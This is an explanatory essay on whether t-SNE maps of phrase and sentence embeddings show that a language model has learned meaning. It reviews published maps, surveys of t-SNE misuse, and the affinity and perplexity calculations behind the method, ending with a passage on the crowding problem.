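# Using t-SNE maps of phrase embeddings to judge whether a model has learned meaning

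## Phrase embeddings and the argument made from a picture

A phrase embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a phrase such as "law school". The list is usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long, too many to take in by eye, so researchers often use a method called t-SNE to reduce it to two numbers, then plot each phrase as a dot. When the dots for related phrases sit close together, researchers tend to conclude that the model has learned something about what the phrases mean. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) includes a well-known early example of such a map. The conclusion depends on several assumptions that the map does not show.

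### Words as points in space

A list of three numbers specifies a point in ordinary space, and a longer list specifies a point in a space with more dimensions. Such a list is called a vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea of representing a word as a vector to Osgood and colleagues, who in 1957 scored words for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. "Heartbreak" became the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "courageous" became (8.0, 5.5, 7.4).

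Modern embeddings come from text instead of ratings. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so training that pulls a word's vector towards the vectors of words that often appear near it also brings words with similar meanings together. The individual numbers in such a vector have no clear interpretation. The important information is where the vectors lie relative to one another in the embedding space, the original many-dimensional space.

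"Close" in that space can mean more than one thing. Jurafsky and Martin give a small example that fits in three dimensions, with each word represented by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia:

| Word | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1683 | 1670 |
| information | 5 | 3982 | 3325 |

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. By this measure, "digital" is about 2,404 units from "cherry" and about 2,833 from "information". "Cherry" is closer because "information" has much larger counts, which put its point much further from the origin.

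Cosine similarity removes this effect by comparing directions only. For vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine of "digital" and "information" is 0.996, while that of "cherry" and "information" is 0.018, which is the answer most people would want.

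Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank neighbours in the same order when every vector has length 1, because the squared Euclidean distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v). For learned embeddings, the choice between them often makes little difference. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) compared sentences by cosine, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences) and got roughly the same results. The toy example shows why a description of a map should still state which measure was used.

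### From several words to one vector

A map shows each phrase as one point, so the phrase's several words must be turned into a single vector. The component that turns text into a vector is called an encoder, and encoders do this in different ways.

Cho and colleagues used a recurrent network, which processes a phrase one word at a time. At each word, the network computes a new vector, called the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current word. After the last word, a final transformation turns the hidden state into the phrase embedding, a vector of 1,000 numbers. Because each hidden state depends on the one before, word order can affect the embedding.

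The simplest alternative is to take the plain mean of the vectors for a phrase's words. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does this for multi-word names, using vectors from older models that store one fixed vector per word. If "law" has the vector (4, 0, 2) and "school" has (0, 4, 2), then "law school" and "school law" both average to (2, 2, 2). The paper also notes that such averages cannot distinguish two people or places that share a name.

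Transformers, the networks behind BERT and today's large language models, produce a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and each vector depends on the surrounding tokens. Averaging these vectors to represent the phrase is called mean pooling. "School" gets a different vector in "law school" than in "school law", so the averages for the two phrases can differ. Another option is to use a single token's vector for the whole phrase. BERT adds a special marker at the start of its input, and many applications use that marker's vector. In models that generate text from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so the natural choice is the last token, the only one whose vector can depend on the entire phrase.

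The choice of how to get an embedding from the model can change the result substantially. Reimers and Gurevych took seven datasets in which people had rated how similar or related two sentences are, and computed the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosine of the embeddings (100 would be perfect agreement). With the same BERT weights, averaging the token vectors gave 54.81 and using the special marker's vector gave 29.19. Averaging the fixed word vectors of GloVe, a much simpler method, gave 61.32.

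Later work has not settled on a best pooling method. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports that mean pooling beat a weighted average with many extra trainable parameters. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while taking the largest value in each dimension across all tokens worked best for social and governance content. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) got consistently worse results when it added an explicit end-of-sequence marker to the input than when it used the ordinary last token. *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 strategies.

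Besides a pooling method, a researcher has to choose which of a transformer's many layers to take token vectors from, and whether to feed in the phrase alone or inside a sentence. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (Yu and Ettinger, 2020) varied all of these across five models. A map of "the model's phrase embeddings" therefore shows embeddings from one layer of one model, produced by one pooling method.

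### What "semantically meaningful" can mean

Reimers and Gurevych are unusual in defining "semantically meaningful". They use it for embeddings in which "semantically similar sentences are close in vector space". This definition specifies the geometry but not what counts as semantically similar, and people who read maps use at least four standards of similarity.

Two phrases can have the same meaning. By Jurafsky and Martin's strict test for words, two words have the same meaning if one can replace the other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true. Few pairs pass this test, so in practice "same" means "nearly the same".

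Two phrases can share a topic. Coffee and a cup have almost no features in common, but they belong to the same everyday event. A surgeon and a scalpel are connected in the same way.

Phrases grouped together on a map can belong to the same semantic category, meaning they name the same kind of thing, such as countries or lengths of time, or they can share a grammatical form, as "at the end of the" and "at the top of the" do. Form is not meaning in the ordinary sense, but it matters here because Cho and colleagues claimed that their representation was both "semantically and syntactically meaningful", and because a group based on form can look like a group based on meaning.

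Short phrases show how these standards come apart:

| Pair | Same meaning | Same topic | Same category | Same form | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average person / ordinary citizen | nearly | yes | yes | yes | none |
| adult female / female adult | nearly | yes | yes | yes | both |
| law school / school law | no | yes | no | yes | both |
| law school / drama school | no | partly | yes | yes | one |
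| law school / sued for damages | no | yes | no | no | none |
| law school / traffic light | no | no | no | yes | none |
| rising prices / falling prices | opposite | yes | yes | yes | one |

A law school is an institution and school law is a body of rules, although both phrases concern law and education. Some of these pairs have human ratings in BiRD, a dataset Yu and Ettinger used, in which people scored 3,345 pairs of two-word phrases for similarity from 0 to 1. "Law school" and "school law" score 0.382, while "adult female" and "female adult" score 0.812, though both pairs simply reverse the word order. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen" share no words but score 0.724. Lexical overlap, the words two phrases have in common, is therefore a poor guide to whether they have similar meanings.

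Topic and category are easy to confuse, and a small change in training can determine which of them an embedding's nearest neighbours share. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Levy and Goldberg that varied only how many words on either side counted as a word's context. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five, they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and "half-blood". Somebody looking at either list would probably call it semantically meaningful, although the first reflects category and the second reflects topic.

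Ratings can also blur the distinction between topic and meaning. Reimers and Gurevych used one collection of political arguments that rates both on a single scale, from 0 for "different topic" to 5 for "completely equivalent". Its standard for similarity is also stricter than most, because two arguments must both make similar claims and give similar reasons.

### Why researchers draw a map

The simplest way to inspect an embedding space is to pick a word and list its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For "frog", Jurafsky and Martin report that one set of GloVe vectors returns "frogs", "toad", "litoria" and four other words, mostly scientific names of frogs. Such a list doesn't require reducing the vectors to two dimensions, as a map does, but it covers only one word at a time. A map can show thousands of phrases at once, including groups that nobody thought to look for.

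That is the main case for maps in de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by 21 specialists. (Like many papers, it calls the two-dimensional picture an "embedding"; here the word always means the original vector.) Such maps have helped the specialists notice clusters of retracted papers in collections of abstracts, and can also expose wrong labels and duplicated records. A published map also lets readers examine data that few of them would download. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers commonly plot a network's hidden layers with the points coloured by class.

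Maps are easy to read because people automatically see nearby things as similar. De Bodt and colleagues consider this both useful and dangerous, since a misleading visual impression is hard to overcome. They see maps mainly as exploratory tools for suggesting hypotheses, which a separate test should then confirm or reject.

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced t-SNE as a technique that gives each datapoint, in this case each phrase, a location on a map of two or three dimensions. It arranges the points so that phrases that are neighbours in the embedding space are, as far as possible, neighbours on the map.

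### The argument, premise by premise

Jurafsky and Martin print a t-SNE map of words around "sweet" with a caption that describes it as "showing that words with similar meanings are nearby in space". This is the argument in its shortest form. It starts from dots on a page and ends with a statement about meaning in a space of 200 dimensions. If the conclusion is that a model has learned the meaning of phrases, the full argument has three premises:

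1. Phrases that form a cluster on the map also form a cluster in the embedding space.
2. Phrases that form a cluster in the embedding space have related meanings, and not merely similar wording or grammar.
3. The grouping comes from training and, for a stronger conclusion, the model uses it.

The first premise is that phrases grouped together on the map are also grouped together in the original embedding space. An argument from clusters on a map needs this premise whatever the dots represent, because a flat map cannot preserve every distance from a space with more dimensions. For example, at most three points on a flat sheet can all be equally far from one another, compared with four in ordinary space and 1,001 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The argument does not need the converse, that phrases that look separate on the map are separate in the original space, but a critic does if they conclude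 from two scattered phrases that the model fails to connect them.

The premise about meaning concerns the embedding space, so a better drawing cannot establish it. Even if "law school", "law firm" and "law degree" do form a cluster in that space, either their common topic or the shared word "law" would explain it. The premise is also ambiguous, because "semantically meaningful" is. "Related" could mean "on the same topic" or, more strictly, "alike in meaning". Finding "rising prices" next to "falling prices" would support the premise on the first reading and count against it on the second.

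A model with random weights also assigns a vector to every phrase. If it represents each word by a random vector and averages them, "law school" will usually lie nearer to "law firm" than to "traffic light", simply because the first two phrases share a word. Phrases can therefore group by topic even when the model has learned nothing. The conclusion that the model has learned meaning depends on the premise that the grouping on the published map goes beyond what such an untrained model would give.

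The stronger conclusion, that the model uses the grouping when it translates or writes, requires that the phrase embedding affect what the model does next. It does in the network of Cho and colleagues, where a second network, the decoder, receives the embedding's 1,000 numbers and produces the French phrase from them. This doesn't show whether the decoder relies on the particular features that put country names together on the map. Mean pooling can raise a more basic problem when a researcher averages the token vectors of a model that doesn't compute this average itself, because the map then shows averaged vectors that the model never uses.

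## Published maps of phrases and sentences, and how they were read

### A phrase map from a translation system

Cho and colleagues built their network to improve an existing English–French translation system, and the map of its phrase embeddings was a short addition at the end of their experiments. The existing system looked up runs of English words in a large table of possible French translations and chose the combination with the best overall score. A "phrase" in such a table need not be a grammatical unit, so the table has entries like "at the end of the", "did not comply with the" and ", as well as".

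The network learned from pairs of phrases in this table, which was built from about 348 million words of text. Cho and colleagues ignored how often each pair occurred, partly so that the network would learn to tell plausible translations from implausible ones rather than which pairs were common. They also limited each language to its 15,000 most frequent words, which covered about 93% of the data, and replaced every other word with the same "unknown" symbol. Two phrases that differ only in their rare words therefore have the same embedding and will almost certainly appear close together on a map, whatever those words mean.

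Cho and colleagues mapped phrases of at least four words from a network called the RNN Encoder–Decoder, using Barnes-Hut-SNE, a faster, approximate version of t-SNE. The figure shows 5,000 randomly selected phrases as points, with three regions enlarged enough to read the words. In one, most of the phrases are about lengths of time, and those with similar grammar are close together. Another contains phrases about countries or regions, and the third contains phrases with similar syntax. Cho and colleagues concluded that "it is clear that the RNN Encoder–Decoder captures both semantic and syntactic structures".

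Just before describing the map, they note that earlier neural language models had learned semantically meaningful embeddings and say they expect something similar from their own. The map confirmed this expectation, and they did not test it further.

They also give few details of how they made the map. They don't report the perplexity, which is the t-SNE setting for roughly how many neighbours to take into account for each point. They also don't say whether they ran t-SNE more than once or how they chose the three regions. The supplement reprints the figure at a larger size, but its caption lists 1,000 points instead of 5,000, without explanation.

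The choice of regions is probably the most serious of these gaps. If each enlarged view held 50 phrases, the three together would show 150 of the 5,000, or 3%. A researcher who searches 5,000 phrases for patches that make sense will probably find some, even if most of the map has no evident order. The views would be better evidence if Cho and colleagues had picked three phrases at random and enlarged the area around each. Elsewhere in the paper, they did pick English phrases at random, from among the longer ones, for two tables of French translations.

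An enlarged view also doesn't show how much of a category lies outside it. The view of countries shows that the phrases in that part of the map mostly concern countries or regions, but other country phrases could be elsewhere. If the sample contained 200 country phrases and only 40 were in the enlarged patch, readers would see a tidy cluster and miss the other 160.

Some selection is hard to avoid in print, because 5,000 phrases don't fit legibly on a page. In the blog post *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Christopher Olah, then an intern at Google, called the paper exciting but noted that it could show only "very small subsections" of its map. He saw no good way to present such data without interactive graphics.

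### What the translation scores add

Cho and colleagues also had numerical evidence from the translation system itself. For each pair in the phrase table, they computed the probability their network gave to the French phrase given the English one, and added it as another score alongside those the system already used. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a system's output with a human translation by counting the word sequences the two share.

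BLEU rose from 33.30 to 33.87 on the test set and from 30.64 to 31.20 on the texts they had used for tuning. Adding a separate neural language model of French brought the test score to 34.64. They didn't report a score with that language model alone, so the 34.64 doesn't show how much the phrase network added to it.

A gain of 0.57 is small, but it suggests that the network's probabilities contained useful information that the phrase table lacked. The decoder learns about the English phrase only through the embedding, so the embedding must contain some of that information. Since a correct translation depends on what the English phrase means, the gain is indirect evidence about meaning.

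A BLEU score doesn't measure which phrases lie near one another in the embedding space. In principle, someone could apply a reversible transformation that scattered the country names, then undo it just before the decoder. The network would produce the same French and get the same BLEU score, but a map of the scrambled space would look completely different. Conversely, an embedding that recorded only that a phrase named a country would produce a perfect cluster of countries, but the decoder couldn't use it to choose between "France" and "Japon".

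The network's French translations are more direct evidence of meaning than either the map or the BLEU score. Cho and colleagues drew 50 translations from the network for each of their randomly chosen English phrases. The phrase "for the first time" was correctly translated as "pour la première fois" in 24 of the 50. For "the past few days", the network produced "les derniers jours" ("the last days") five times and "quelques jours" ("a few days"), which drops "past", five times. A reader can check these translations one at a time, but a mistake could come from either the decoder or the embedding.

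### Two pictures of one kind of model

A few months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) applied a similar design to whole sentences in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Their encoder, a four-layer recurrent network trained on 12 million sentences, represented each sentence by 8,000 numbers. They argued that because a translation is roughly a paraphrase of the original, training a network to translate should encourage it to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

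Sutskever and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a few example phrases using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the two directions along which the embeddings vary most and plots each one's position along them. They described the phrases as "clustered by meaning", and meaning in these examples depended mainly on word order. From the plot, they claimed that the embeddings are sensitive to word order and change fairly little when an active sentence becomes passive.

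The plot supports the claim about word order better than the claim about the passive. PCA keeps only two directions, and dropping the others never moves points further apart. Phrases are therefore at least as far apart in the embedding space as they are on the plot, and those that look close may differ along the dropped directions. Showing that active and passive versions are close would require their distances in the full space, which Sutskever and colleagues don't give.

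When Olah applied t-SNE to sentence vectors from the same translation project, he was surprised to see a quite different pattern, with sentences grouped mainly by their first word. Sentences that opened with a quotation mark formed one cluster, with smaller clusters inside it for those that continued with "I" or "We". In some places, sentences with similar first words, such as "This" and "That", mixed together.

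He suggested two possible reasons. The vector is taken just before the network outputs the first French word, so it may emphasise what the network needs for that word. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, because the network can use the previous French word for every later one.

The model that Olah mapped seems to have read English sentences in their normal order, since he notes that Sutskever and colleagues later switched to feeding them in backwards. The encoder would therefore have read the first word of each sentence earliest, so the grouping is unlikely to come simply from the most recent word having the strongest effect on the embedding.

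Three short sentences show how the two findings conflict. "Anna helped Ben" and "Ben helped Anna" differ in both meaning and first word, so a plot that separates them fits either account. "Ben was helped by Anna" helps distinguish the accounts, because it would be near "Anna helped Ben" if the embedding space were organised by meaning, and near "Ben helped Anna" if it were organised by first words. The claim that the passive makes little difference implies the first result, while Olah's map suggests the second.

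Both could still be right. Reversing the input may have changed what the vectors emphasise, and the choice of examples may matter too. A few phrases built from the same words differ in little besides word order and voice. Ordinary sentences differ in many more ways, and a bias toward the first word could then outweigh everything else.

Olah's map is useful evidence because it counts against a semantic reading. He described the overall pattern, which was about wording. Someone hoping to find meaning could instead have enlarged only the patch where "This" and "That" sentences mix, and presented it as a cluster of related sentences. Olah hadn't expected the pattern he found, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation than it is for the country names. But he reports no measurement in the embedding space, so his clusters depend just as much on the assumption that clusters on the map are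 also clusters in that space.

### Colour as a choice

The same blog post contains a more typical map of single words. Olah used WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning, to colour the words by category. He found areas for cities, food, body parts and feelings, and concluded that the network had learned to put similar words close together.

He then showed a word map that didn't identify which word each dot represented, and called it "essentially useless". At best, a viewer could tell that the data probably weren't random. t-SNE produces the positions, but a reader can see meaning in them only through the labels and colours the researcher adds. A researcher who colours five categories that happen to form neat patches, and leaves the rest grey, makes the same kind of selection as one who enlarges three regions.

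Even categories chosen honestly can mislead readers. Olah also mapped Wikipedia articles, and readers could colour the points by Wikipedia's own categories. He warned them that every human being belongs to the category "applied ethics", because "people" falls under "personhood", which falls under "issues in ethics". Selecting that category would colour a large part of the sports cluster, since many of its articles are about individual athletes.

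### Google's evidence for a shared language of meaning

Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) used maps to support a more ambitious claim in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They trained a single network to translate between several languages, using a marker at the start of each sentence to specify the output language. A network trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could also translate Portuguese to Spanish, a pair that was not in its training data. They call this zero-shot translation.

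This led the researchers to ask whether the network represents sentences with the same meaning in similar ways regardless of language. Such a representation is called an interlingua. The old idea in machine translation was that a system would translate from any language into the interlingua, and from there into any other language.

Their maps show a sequence of points for each sentence, because the network computes a new context vector each time it produces a piece of the translation. This vector is a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors for the source sentence. The weights reflect how relevant each part of the source is to the piece the network is about to produce.

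For the main map, Johnson and colleagues collected 74 sentences, each available in English, Japanese and Korean. A network trained on English–Japanese and English–Korean translated every version into the other two languages, which gave 444 translations and 9,978 context vectors, or about 22 per translation. They used t-SNE to place these vectors in three dimensions and drew lines between the points of each translation, so each translation appears as a strand. Strands for the same sentence had the same randomly chosen colour.

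The map showed distinct clusters, each in a single colour. An enlarged view showed one cluster, which contained translations of a sentence about the height of the stratosphere, coloured again by source language. All three languages appeared in it. The second colouring is valuable because it tests whether the clusters reflected language more than content, in which case each would have contained only one source language.

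The clusters look tight partly because of the method, not because the model has learned meaning. All the points on a strand are blends of the same encoder vectors, so they would tend to lie near one another in almost any network. The six translations of a sentence also start from only three source texts, so each strand has a partner with nearly identical input. Strands from different source languages also join up, and this is the finding that matters for the claim about meaning.

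Shared text may also explain some of that. The stratosphere sentence contains "10km" and "50km", and Johnson and colleagues mention elsewhere that numbers, dates and names often look the same in Japanese and Korean text. A sentence without such shared text would have been a stronger example to enlarge.

They also published a less favourable map, from the network that had learned Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. It showed 153 sentences translated in those two directions and in the zero-shot direction, Portuguese to Spanish. Many of the zero-shot translations formed a large region of their own, apart from the translations of the same sentences in the other directions, though others lay near them. This network therefore did not appear to use a shared representation for a good number of sentences.

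Johnson and colleagues didn't stop at the picture. They asked whether the separation affected translation quality, and measured it in the full space of 1,024 dimensions. Comparing two translations there is awkward, because they usually have different numbers of context vectors. Their solution was to treat each translation as a path, with straight lines between successive vectors, and to average the distance between the two paths at evenly spaced places:

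dissimilarity(γ₁, γ₂) = (1/m) Σ d(γ₁(i/(m−1)), γ₂(i/(m−1))), summed over i = 0, 1, …, m−1.

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the two paths, each running from 0 at its start to 1 at its end, d is the distance between two points, and m is the number of vectors in the longer translation. If the translations have three and five vectors, m is 5, and the formula compares the paths at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. On the three-vector path, ¼ and ¾ each fall halfway between two vectors.

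For each zero-shot translation, they measured its distance from a translation of the same sentence in a direction the network had trained on, and compared that distance with the zero-shot translation's BLEU score. The correlation was −0.42. Translations that lay further away tended to be worse, but distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation in BLEU scores (0.42 squared). Some of the correlation could come from a third factor, such as sentence difficulty, since difficult sentences might produce both unusual vectors and poor translations.

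This is still better evidence than the map alone, because it doesn't depend on t-SNE representing the space accurately and it links the geometry to something the network does. But it applies only to the Portuguese–Spanish network. For the English–Japanese–Korean map, a similar check would test whether translations of the same sentence are closer to each other in the full space than translations of different sentences. Johnson and colleagues don't report one.

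The paper's wording becomes more confident between the abstract and the conclusion. The abstract claims only that the analysis "hints at" a universal interlingua, and the discussion of the Portuguese–Spanish network calls for further investigation. The conclusion treats the maps as showing that the models learn "a form of interlingua representation" that covers every pair of languages they handle. The separate region on the paper's second map is hard to reconcile with that claim.

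Another result in the paper suggests that any sharing was partial. In a larger model covering 12 language pairs, translating from Spanish to Japanese through English scored 18.00 BLEU, while direct zero-shot translation scored 9.14. The gap would probably be smaller if the network represented Spanish and English sentences in the same way, although the decoder's lack of training on this language pair could explain part of it.

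### How common are doubtful readings?

Measuring how often people misread maps requires looking across many papers. Two research groups have surveyed the use of t-SNE and similar methods in published work. Neither looked specifically at language models, so their figures describe general habits rather than an error rate for maps of phrases.

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis published since 2008. UMAP is a newer method that, like t-SNE, concentrates on keeping neighbours together. They sorted what people do with such maps into seven tasks, and used earlier experiments to judge which methods suit which tasks. By their definition, a paper misuses a method if it applies it to a task that depends on structure the method doesn't aim to preserve. Applied to a map of phrases, the seven tasks would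 look like this:

| Task | Example on a map of phrases | Suits t-SNE? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which phrases are closest to "law school"? | yes |
| Finding outliers | Does any phrase stand apart from every group? | yes |
| Finding clusters | Is there a group of country names? | yes |
| Comparing distances between points | Is "traffic light" twice as far from "law school" as "drama school" is? | no |
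| Judging how well classes separate | How cleanly do the countries, in red, separate from the durations, in blue? | no |
| Comparing distances between clusters | Are the countries closer to the cities than to the durations? | no |
| Comparing the density of clusters | Are the countries more alike than the durations, because their dots are packed more tightly? | no |

By this standard, t-SNE suited Cho and colleagues' work because they were looking for clusters. That judgement rests partly on a user study in which people identified clusters more successfully with t-SNE and UMAP than with other methods. This comparison does not guarantee that any particular cluster is real.

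t-SNE is suitable for finding the single-colour clusters in Johnson and colleagues' map, but the clean gaps between the colours are not a suitable measure of how distinct the sentences are. According to a 2025 preprint of the same survey, several studies have found that t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate the separation between classes.

t-SNE appeared in 75 of the 136 papers covered by the preprint, and UMAP in 31. t-SNE was misused the most times, but UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. Most of the misuse was in the four unsuitable tasks in the table. People generally chose a suitable method to find neighbours or clusters, but many kept using t-SNE or UMAP to compare distances or densities.

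Many papers don't state what task a map is for, so Jeon and colleagues had to infer it from the examples. Two of the researchers first categorised the papers independently, with an agreement of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the differences in three rounds of discussion.

In 44% of the papers, the researchers gave no reason for choosing their method. Others cited its popularity or the visually distinct clusters it produces. But researchers who choose a method because it tends to draw clear groups can't then treat clear groups as a discovery about the data. Jeon and colleagues also found a paper that called t-SNE stable because of its "non-convex optimization". Non-convexity can in fact make t-SNE unstable, because the method can settle on different arrangements depending on where it starts.

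To find out why misuse persists, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use these methods, half from visual analytics and half from other fields. Several thought of t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", meaning that no reviewer would question the choice. The team then interviewed eight specialists about why earlier warnings had failed. Jeon and colleagues concluded that most practitioners know too little about the methods and have little motivation to read the papers that explain them. The pattern of misuse was similar in papers published before and after influential guides to reading t-SNE and UMAP came out in 2016 and 2019.

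Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, looked outside computer science, counting citations in 21,249 papers and then closely reading 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common kind of reading, found in 46 of the 71, was to interpret several clusters together, for example by comparing them. In 34, researchers gave a meaning to whole regions or axes of the plot. That can be legitimate with PCA, the most common method in the sample, but the axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning.

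They found that researchers often use such plots as an "ad-hoc statistical test". The researchers already believe that their data contain certain groups, and they take seeing those groups on the plot as confirmation. Cho and colleagues did much the same when they expected meaningful embeddings and then found them on a map. Unlike in a real statistical test, nobody decides in advance what would count as failure or works out how often such a picture would appear by chance.

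Researchers often treat a successful check of this sort as grounds for reading more from the map. In one of the biology papers, the researchers made a t-SNE map of lung cells and first confirmed that it separated diseased tissue from healthy tissue. They then coloured the same map by two proteins to look for new patterns. That check gives some assurance about the known groups, but very little about the proteins. Similarly, a map that groups country names correctly gives no assurance about how the model represents politeness or negation.

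Cashman and colleagues also describe a chemistry paper that tried to distinguish turmeric species by their chemical make-up. A PCA plot did not separate the species clearly, and the chemists mentioned this in the text without printing the plot. They then used a supervised method, which is given the species of every sample and looks for directions that separate them, and it produced three distinct groups. Because this method was given the species, the separation was weaker evidence than the same separation in the PCA plot would have been.

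## How t-SNE places phrases on the page

t-SNE works only from the distances between phrase embeddings, so the words themselves play no part in where the dots go. It converts the distances into affinities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 for how strongly two phrases count as neighbours. It then puts one dot per phrase on a page, calculates affinities for the dots as well, and moves the dots in small steps to bring the two sets of affinities closer together.

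Four phrases are enough to follow the calculation. Let A and B be durations ("the past few days" and "the last two weeks"), and let C and D be countries ("the United Kingdom" and "the Czech Republic"). Suppose the distance in the embedding space is 1 within each pair and 2 between any duration and any country, so the squared distances are 1 and 4.

Four points can have these distances in three dimensions but not on a flat page, so even a map of four phrases has to distort some of the distances. If the phrases are the corners of a rectangle, for example, the diagonals are longer than the sides, but in the data all four distances between a duration and a country are equal.

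### Affinities in the embedding space

The affinity of phrase i to phrase j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²), summed over every phrase k other than i.

Here d is the distance in the embedding space. The numerator is the height at phrase j of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on phrase i, and the bandwidth σᵢ sets the curve's width. Dividing by the sum makes the affinities of each phrase add up to 1. Van der Maaten and Hinton interpret p(j|i) as the probability of drawing phrase j if one neighbour of phrase i were drawn at random, with each phrase's chance proportional to the height of i's curve at that phrase.

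With a bandwidth of 1, the curve around A has height exp(−1/2) = 0.607 at B and exp(−4/2) = 0.135 at C and D. The three heights sum to 0.877, so A's affinity to B is 0.607/0.877 = 0.691, and its affinities to C and D are 0.154 each. B is half as far from A as C is, but its affinity is about four and a half times as large.

The bandwidth matters a great deal to these numbers:

| Bandwidth | A's affinity to B | A's affinity to C and to D, each | Perplexity |
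|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.154 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.289 | 2.95 |

Perplexity, in the last column, measures how many neighbours a phrase effectively has. It is 2 raised to the power H, where H is the entropy of the phrase's affinities in bits:

H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

A phrase that divided its affinity equally among k others would have a perplexity of k. At a bandwidth of 1, the entropy for A is 1.20 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2.3. A very narrow curve makes B practically A's only neighbour, while a very wide one gives all three other phrases almost equal shares of A's affinity.

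Researchers choose the perplexity, and t-SNE finds the bandwidth for each phrase that produces it. A larger bandwidth always gives a higher perplexity, so the program can search by repeatedly halving an interval. Suppose the target is 2.3 and the bandwidth must lie between 0.5 and 2. The program tries the midpoint, 1.25, and gets a perplexity of 2.68, which is too high. It then tries 0.875, the midpoint of the lower half, and gets 1.97, which is too low. It keeps halving the interval until it closes in on a bandwidth of 1. *A Review of t-SNE* (Jung, Dagobert and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure used in scikit-learn, a software library. That procedure starts from a fixed guess and doubles or halves it until the answer lies between two values, then starts taking midpoints.

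van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the usual range for perplexity. Every phrase gets its own bandwidth because some parts of an embedding space are more crowded than others. A single bandwidth that took in 30 neighbours in a dense patch of country names might take in none around an unusual phrase. With a separate search for each phrase, bandwidths tend to be small in dense regions and large in sparse ones.

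This has the side effect that affinities can be lopsided. Suppose that "traffic light" is far from everything, and that its nearest neighbour is A. Its wide curve gives A a substantial affinity, but A's narrower curve gives "traffic light" almost none, because A has B close by. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by the number of phrases, n:

p(i, j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

These joint affinities sum to 1 over the whole map when we count every pair in both orders. For the four phrases, they are (0.691 + 0.691)/8 = 0.173 within a pair and (0.154 + 0.154)/8 = 0.039 across pairs.

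The averaging gives every phrase, even an isolated one, enough weight to influence the map. With one bandwidth for the whole dataset, an isolated phrase such as "traffic light" would have tiny affinities to all the others, so its dot could go almost anywhere with little effect on the error t-SNE minimizes. Under the averaged formula, each phrase's joint affinities add up to at least 1/(2n).

### Where cosine or Euclidean distance comes in

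Researchers can choose how to measure d(i, j), the distance in the first formula. The later formulas are the same for any choice, and distances on the page are always Euclidean. The usual default for d(i, j) is also Euclidean distance, so if embeddings differ greatly in length, a map can have the same problem as Jurafsky and Martin's table, where "digital" was closer to "cherry" than to "information".

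Two common ways to use cosine instead give slightly different affinities. One is to scale every embedding to length 1 and keep Euclidean distance. The other is to use cosine distance, defined as 1 minus the cosine, as d. If three phrases have cosines of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 with A, their squared Euclidean distances from A after scaling are 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4, which are evenly spaced. Their squared cosine distances are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, where the second gap is more than twice the first. Both methods put the neighbours in the same order, but no choice of bandwidth can turn one set of affinities into the other.

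Scaling the embeddings also avoids a problem with the fast version of t-SNE, which finds neighbours with a search that depends on a detour never being shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance doesn't meet this condition. For three vectors at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance from first to last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector add up to 0.59.

Many researchers also shorten the embeddings before running t-SNE, which is then fitted to the distances between the shortened vectors. Van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce their data to 30 dimensions, to save time and suppress noise. De Bodt and colleagues warn that this can change the map, especially if the discarded dimensions contain much of the variation.

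### The crowding problem

Stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis introduced in 2002, uses a bell curve to calculate affinities on the map as well as in the original space. Its maps tend to have dots squeezed together in the middle, with no clear gaps between groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem, and it arises because a page has much less room than a space with many dimensions.

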